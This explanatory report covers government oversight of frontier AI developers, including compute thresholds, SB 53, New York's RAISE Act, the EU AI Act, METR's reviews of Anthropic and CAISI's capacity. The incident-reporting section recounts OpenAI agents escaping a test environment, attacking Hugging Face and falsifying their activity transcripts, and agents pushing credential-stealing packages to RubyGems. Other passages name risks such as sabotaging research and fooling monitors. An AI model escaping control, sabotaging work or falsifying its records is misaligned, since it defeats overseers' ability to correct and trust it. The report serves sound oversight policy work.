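# Government oversight of frontier AI companies: assessing risks, forecasting progress and weighing benefits against harms

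## What government oversight of a frontier AI developer involves

In overseeing frontier AI companies, legislatures, regulators, public testing bodies and courts try to find out what the most capable AI models can do and to limit the harm they might cause. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten, and says each frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. It also argues that the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty, because experts disagree about how to measure the risks, when they will arise and how to respond. To judge a frontier model, a government depends mostly on information from the company that made it, and the company has reasons to withhold some of that information.

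### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer without having been built specifically for any of these tasks.

Many laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because "among the most capable" is too vague for a statute. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later modifications as well as the original training run. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly what a leading AI chip could perform in 2023, would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, while 100,000 such chips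 at full speed would take just under twelve days.

Most of that computation has traditionally gone into pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They then add other software, including filters that catch harmful requests and tools that let the model browse the web or run programs. A model that uses such tools to pursue a goal with little human help is an agent.

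A model's abilities can keep changing after its initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in mid-2025 that, by industry observers' estimates, post-training had grown from about 1% of a model's training computation to between 10 and 20%. Newer models also do better with more computing time for each answer. Two models with the same training computation can therefore differ a good deal, and a single model can improve after an examiner tests it and before a customer uses it.

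A developer's staff may use a model internally well before it is released to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this internal use differs from release. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. The developer often uses such a model to help build its successor. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code.

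A developer can release a model as a service that runs on the developer's own computers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The developer can monitor how people use a service and switch it off if necessary, but it cannot recall published weights. People who download the weights can also remove the safeguards more easily than users of a service can.

### Where harm can arise

A model can be stolen as soon as training has made it worth stealing. Its weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or any monitoring.

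AI models have the widest access and the fewest safeguards when their developers use them internally. A model working on its developer's systems may pursue a goal that nobody gave it, or an attacker may have tampered with it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that such a model could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code, or poison the next model's training data. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could also redirect an internal system towards harmful ends, on purpose or through badly written instructions. It is very hard for outsiders to establish how often any of this happens.

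Releasing a model gives many more people access to it, including some who are hostile. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Models can also cause harm by accident when they invent facts or write faulty code, and a model running as an agent may act on its mistake before a person notices.

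A dangerous ability can exist well before release. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The news led the White House to consider government review of such models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The model already had this ability by then, so an insider could have misused it or a thief could have stolen it.

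Most frontier AI law in the United States covers only catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm from one incident. SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it counts only harm caused in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. If a model contributed to ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people and injured nobody else, 400 people would be dead but no single incident would meet the threshold. Job losses are also excluded. European rules are broader, and CSIS lists violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment among the incidents they cover. One reason for the narrower American focus is that courts can award compensation to the victims of many smaller harms afterwards, whereas the damage from a catastrophe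 may exceed anything a company could pay.

### What developers publish and what they keep

A safety framework is a developer's written rules for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Frameworks commonly use thresholds. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, decides which test results would indicate that a model has it, and commits to particular safeguards once a model produces those results.

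Oversight is difficult because the developer also interprets the results, and a written threshold does not settle who decides that a model has passed it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Its reviewers had seen a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and other unpublished data.

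When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a report, often called a "system card" or "model card". California requires the report to give at least the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A summary gives a conclusion and perhaps some of the reasoning, but the company can keep the underlying test data private.

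These documents give the least detail about how companies use their models internally. Charnock and colleagues found that neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers should disclose about internal use, so they drew up a list. It includes how long models run without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tested the model's ability to consistently fool its monitors. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), outsiders also know far less about how companies decide to put a model into internal use than about how they decide to release one.

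Some of this imbalance is unavoidable. The developer chose the training data, ran the tests and saw what went wrong. Outsiders cannot repeat the work cheaply, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, and some details would help an attacker. Once a product is released, customers, researchers and journalists produce evidence about it that its maker cannot control, but internal use produces no such evidence. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing. An AI regulator needs information to know what to ask for, but only its own legal powers could compel companies to provide that information.

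Even evaluators whom a developer invites in may be unable to publish all their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to internal data, then redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative because, it said, the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a serious reason, but the public must now take much of METR's judgement on trust. A regulator with a legal right of access and a duty of confidentiality could examine such evidence without publishing it.

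Some evidence suggests that this kind of access is useful. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, non-public versions of the filters that protect their models. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found several ways around the filters, and that the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. They also report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

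### Who does what

A legislature writes the law, which sets out whom it covers, what companies must do and what happens if they don't. It also funds the work of the regulator, testing bodies and courts. The regulator applies the law to particular companies by collecting reports, asking questions and pursuing violations. Testing bodies measure what models can do and how well safeguards hold up. Courts decide whether a company broke the law and whether a regulator exceeded its powers.

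California divides oversight among several state bodies. The legislature passed SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries about internal use. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Each year the Department of Technology recommends whether to update the law's definitions, and the legislature decides whether to act. But Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification in the law, so the state relies on what developers report about their own tests.

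At the federal level, by contrast, CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but no frontier AI statute specifies what must follow from the results. A tester can establish that a model is able to break into a simulated company network, but accountable officials should decide whether that is tolerable, given who will have access and what the model is worth to everybody else. Officials sometimes use other legal powers to act. On June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export-control directive blocking access by non-US citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

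### The questions an overseer has to answer

Whichever institution is acting, it faces six questions, and a mistake in an early answer carries over into the later ones.

1. Which companies and models does the law cover? A low threshold floods a small agency with reports from firms that pose little danger. A high one can miss a small model with unusual abilities.
2. What does the government know about them? Its sources include companies' reports, its own tests, inspections and employees who come forward.
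3. How likely are the harms, and how large? A test of ability is only part of the answer, since risk also depends on who would try to misuse the model and what would stop them.
4. What is coming? The best models improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years, so a rule drafted with today's models in mind will mostly apply to later ones.
5. What are the benefits? A model that finds software flaws for an attacker can find them for the people who fix them, and a delay withholds it from both.
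6. What should the government do? It can ask for more evidence, require stronger safeguards, or order a company to suspend a model.

Governments will rarely get complete answers in time. If they act early, they may adopt useless or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to risks in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Rules that produce information are attractive partly because they ease the dilemma before anyone has settled it.

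### Where things stand in December 2026

Binding rules mainly cover disclosure and companies' own risk management. California and New York have enacted such laws for frontier developers, and Illinois has approved one. The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm, though whether it applies to internal use is unresolved, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary arrangements: a framework for giving the government access to models before release, CAISI's testing agreements, and a White House accord with six companies. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Congress is considering three serious frontier AI bills, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest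 AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

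## Deciding which companies are covered and what they must disclose

Lawmakers can regulate frontier AI models, how people use them, or the companies that build them. This choice determines who has to report to the government, and about what. California and New York start with the model, defining a frontier developer as a company that trains one above a certain size. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers should start with the company instead.

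### Models, uses or companies

Use-based rules set conditions for particular applications, such as screening job applicants, and bind whoever runs the application. Supporters say this leaves developers free to experiment without licences or detailed technical standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that the burden still reaches developers, because high compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI. They point to the EU's AI Act and the American state bills that followed it. Use-based rules also come too late for some of the worst frontier risks, because a thief can copy a model's weights, or a model can sabotage its developer's research, before any customer has used the model.

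Model-based rules cover any model with certain properties, usually a large amount of training computation. They burden a few developers and leave everyone else free to use the model as they like. The best-known American attempt, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. That month OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

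A law could instead name dangerous properties, such as a persistent tendency to deceive people. But researchers still disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them. Such properties would also probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. And duties that began only after somebody had found a danger would not help anyone find it.

Entity-based rules hold large enough companies responsible for all of their frontier development, including work that has little to do with any one model's properties, such as guarding secret algorithms or watching for insiders who might sabotage safety systems. American governments have long regulated banks and insurers this way, partly because financial products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the duties could begin when a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, reaches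 a certain level. They would keep some rules for models and uses to supplement these duties.

This approach can miss dangerous models built by small companies. A small company might discover a much cheaper training method, or download published weights and strip out the safeguards. *California SB 53* (2025) accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may call for more legislation. For now, the case for entity-based rules is strong for risks inside the leading companies, because these companies are few and know in advance that they will be covered. Covering everyone else requires an additional measure, such as a power to designate an individual model as dangerous whatever its developer's size.

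### What a threshold measures

Engineers estimate the amount of computation in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then multiplying the result by 6. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations, about two to produce a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

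Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.8 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 operations

If a developer pre-trains a 500-billion-parameter model with 8.4 × 10^25 operations, it reaches 84% of California's threshold of 10^26. If post-training accounts for an eighth of the total, which is within the range that industry observers gave in 2025, the total rises to 9.6 × 10^25, still just below the threshold. The total could be higher if the developer used another model of the same size to write five trillion of the training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic text would have taken another 5 × 10^24 operations. If the law counts them, the total is 1.01 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

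Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether repeated work counts when a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, whether an experimental technique counts if it added nothing, and whether all of a model's later computation counts as training if it keeps learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. A company that knows the answers can also plan a run to stop just under the threshold, at 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

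Efficiency gains can also let capable models fall below the threshold. Assume, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. Two years later, a developer could match the 1.01 × 10^26 model with about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. If the original could help somebody make a biological weapon, so could the new one, but its developer would not have to report it. Extra training after the main run can have a similar effect. Adding 1% to the 8.4 × 10^25 run, all of it spent on practising cyberattacks, might greatly change what the model can do but would leave it below the threshold. Letting a finished model reason for longer also improves its answers without adding any training computation.

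A compute threshold can also cover models that pose little new danger. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10^26 operations. If the data were poor, or if the best models had since moved far ahead, the model might be no more dangerous than ones people had used for years, but its maker would still have to file. As chips get cheaper, more such models will exceed the threshold, and a regulator with few technical staff will spend more of its time on them.

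Revenue and spending are easier to check, since accountants already audit them. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a revenue threshold would miss an independent laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing. Spending on research or computing power is a closer measure of what a company might build, though companies could divide it among affiliates or dispute what counts as AI research. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's law originally combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs, before lawmakers adopted California's definitions. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set duties by tiers of size.

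None of these measures tracks danger closely. A spending threshold that covers the whole company, combined with a computation threshold to catch unusual newcomers, would probably miss less than either alone.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 is deliberately milder than the bill Newsom vetoed. It does not require a "kill switch" to shut a model down or set a fixed testing regime. CSIS recounts that legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. According to Brookings, the reasoning was that California would begin with structured transparency and build the evidence for later regulation.

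The law has two tiers. Every company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that they must also send the Office of Emergency Services their catastrophic risk assessments, which cover the company's internal use of its models. The California Legislature exempted these assessments, incident reports and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports on to lawmakers, the governor, federal authorities and other relevant state bodies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

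SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who report dangers if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers must tell these employees about their rights and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An engineer without those responsibilities may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

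New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law after long negotiations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, but wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill had already lost a requirement to use third-party evaluators.

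New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law in two important ways. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write detailed rules under it (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must also keep up-to-date filings on their ownership and business. This is closer to how the department already supervises banks and insurers, and to what Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind. The office may also accept federal standards for incident reports in place of New York's own, according to the law firm Davis Polk. However, CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the act.

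The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, it presumes a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it allows regulators to designate smaller models as well. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells out these duties.

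Signatories to the Code send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. They publish summaries only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, companies publish their frameworks and give officials relatively little else. The documents may therefore tell the European regulator more than California's officials learn, but tell the public less. The EU's AI Act also extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations.

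| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest penalty | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | In force from January 1, 2027 | Future of Privacy Forum; Pozza and colleagues |
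| EU AI Act | Under the Code: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | AI Act; Code of Practice |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the state's cap at $1 million per violation and does not distinguish repeat offences. None of the American penalties would be a significant expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, unless prosecutors could count many violations at once. By contrast, a 3% fine on a company with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion.

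New York has no enforcement record yet because its law does not apply until January. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and will treat them with "increased trust".

### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 AI agents were involved. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and some agents falsified the transcripts of their activity. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that it is uncertain whether the law required the report.

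The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" predates its rules on general-purpose models and was written for finished AI systems. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers generally take "property" to mean physical objects, and on that reading OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

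The Commission takes a wider view, and its guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, such as cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights. The Code requires a report if a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to such a breach. The Institute finds this reading persuasive because regulators need the reports to learn about new dangers, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts.

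A second gap is that the Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, also took part, and the Institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument for reporting nothing.

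OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests the uncertainty has practical effects. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

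California's definition is even narrower. SB 53 sorts critical safety incidents into four categories, and the Institute points out that three apply only after physical harm has occurred. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of an unreleased model and nobody was physically harmed, the developer would often not have to report it to the state. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Developers can rarely be sure of that, and one that doesn't want to report can easily decide that the risk has not increased.

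SB 53 requires an incident report to state only when the incident happened, why it meets the definition and whether the model was in internal use, along with a brief description. The law does not authorize the state to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. Developers must also submit confidential summaries of internal risk every quarter, but these cover only the assessments they chose to carry out, so a developer that assesses risk less carefully has less to report.

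The computing threshold also causes problems for incident reporting. SB 53 requires reports only for models above 10^26 operations, and public data do not show whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack was that large. The Institute proposes attaching the duty to the developer, so that a frontier company would report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would apply Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach to incident reporting, the one part of the law where the model-based definition has already caused doubt.

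The Institute would also replace judgements about risk with observable events: a model getting around its developer's controls, a model carrying out a cyberattack, or somebody stealing unreleased weights. Developers would have to report these events whether or not they caused harm. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, keep the evidence for five years and report near misses. The state could compel records and testimony, and confidentially warn other developers with the same weakness. Under Executive Order N-9-26, California officials must recommend amendments, including a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

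Tougher duties could still discourage companies from looking for problems. Aviation regulators have dealt with this by shielding people from sanctions when they report incidents, and the Institute suggests that the AI Office could offer a softer version by treating developers that report everything as acting in good faith. A sensible limit would be to protect companies for reporting an incident but not for the negligence that caused it, so that a careless company could not escape penalties just by filing a report.

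### What METR found at Anthropic

Incident reports cover particular events, so they do not capture the pace of a company's research, which may matter more. In August 2026 Anthropic stated in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though still less than twofold. Readers can use METR's two documents of November 5 to compare that statement with what the company knew.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the other information it received: measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power, test scores for internal models,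 Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented.

METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

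Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

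That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period of progress before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. The tests also have clear right answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate, but the published data alone could not rule out a much smaller change.

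Recent unreleased models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only public models could attribute the recent gains to a single jump with Mythos. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. A law that requires disclosure only at release would delay access to those data.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of the speedup, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the computers to run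 it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted details of bottlenecks and forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress, and key intermediate measurements. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and useful to rival laboratories.

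An earlier METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing. The later reviewers had much deeper access and learned more, but they could publish a smaller share of their most important evidence.

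METR also compared the public version of the August report with a private one, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

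The public sentence was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Those omissions matter because Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted public version, from which she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

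That went further than METR's own review, which had called it only plausible that the mid-July models were past the early-warning threshold. METR's baseline was the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, so a doubling on METR's measure is not necessarily a doubling under Anthropic's policy. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

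METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that it, too, did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose size and wording made it weak evidence about the level of risk.

METR could make these criticisms because Anthropic had agreed to give it access. SB 53 would have required the company to show California the private estimate only if the estimate was part of a catastrophic risk assessment that the company had to summarize. The Institute for Law & AI proposes quarterly reports that cover the risks of automated AI research and any finding that a model has reached, or will probably soon reach, a dangerous ability. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR assessment. A subpoena could produce that document quickly, but a standing duty to report would also cover future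 estimates and companies that have never given METR access.

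## Giving lawmakers and regulators the staff, money and advice they need

If Congress subpoenaed METR's full assessment of Anthropic, someone in government would need the expertise to check it. METR's team spent about 28 person-weeks on one question about one company. The federal government has few people who could do similar work, and Congress, which decides how many more to hire, has even less expertise of its own.

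### Technical advice for Congress

Congress once had its own technology office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created in 1972 to explain the likely effects of new technologies before members legislated on them. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and approved its studies. Its staff worked with panels of outside experts and interested groups. The office published about 750 reports, which usually set out several policy options without recommending one. A 1983 report found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

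Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Republicans had just won both chambers on a promise to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own spending. The OTA cost about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its studies often took 18 months or more and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives had distrusted it since it questioned President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so reviving it would mainly take money and a new board.

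Two other congressional agencies now do parts of the job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, set up a science and technology team in 2019. The GAO has legal access to agencies' records, so it is well placed to investigate whether a body such as CAISI is doing its work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions in confidence, sometimes within days, by explaining existing law and research. Neither agency routinely tests frontier models.

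Fellowships also bring scientists and engineers into congressional offices, usually for a year or two and often with outside funding. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress run the best-known ones. Fellows can help a great deal while Congress is writing a bill, but most have left by the time it needs to check how the law is working. In October 2026, no House member appeared to have anyone on their personal staff who worked only on AI, according to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting a fellow to be the first. Moran said that in other offices AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle".

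A revived OTA could give Congress long studies under bipartisan control, which it cannot get from fellows or short briefings. House appropriators included $6 million to restart the office in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed the question for Congress that year and recommended strengthening the GAO and the research service instead. A serious objection is that long studies are too slow for AI. An 18-month study begun in mid-2025 would reach Congress around the end of 2026, after developers had replaced every model in it. A new office would also have to publish short updates.

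The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, serves both chambers of Parliament and is best known for four-page briefings that outside experts review before publication. It has a small staff and relies heavily on doctoral students on short placements. Congress could set up a similar office cheaply, but a committee could not judge from a four-page briefing whether a developer's safety tests were any good.

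Responsibility for AI is also scattered across committees, a problem that a proposed Senate committee on AI would address. In the House, for example, the Science Committee has handled the bill on CAISI, while Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, sits on Energy and Commerce. A single committee could keep specialist staff from one Congress to the next and call the same companies back to explain what had changed. But it would also give lobbyists one obvious target, and the existing committees would probably not give up their authority over defence, trade or consumer protection. Expanding the GAO team is probably the quickest way to improve technical advice, because the team already has staff, legal powers and the trust of both parties.

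### CAISI and its counterparts abroad

CAISI has the federal government's most concentrated expertise in frontier AI, but it is small. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) put its full-time staff at 20 to 30 in March and its total funding since 2024 at $30 million. The Commerce secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan have together given it 21 tasks, from testing models for biological and chemical dangers to helping organize a hackathon.

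No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can reorganize it at will. Its access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired and fired a CAISI director within days in April, that the next director resigned after a few months, and that the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

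In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. If CAISI's staff had not grown since March, the three officials would make up at least a tenth of it. The move would take experienced managers from an organization that already lacks a permanent head, though some people think a closer connection to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

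The House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25 to advance a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law. The bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would require the Commerce Department to establish CAISI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology within 60 days of enactment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with an appropriation of up to $10 million for 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers.

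The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's annual budget. Mahmood puts the British government's total commitment at more than $330 million, compared with $39 million for Singapore's institute and $36 million for Canada's. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. But it is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so a developer that refused testing would face bad publicity but no fine.

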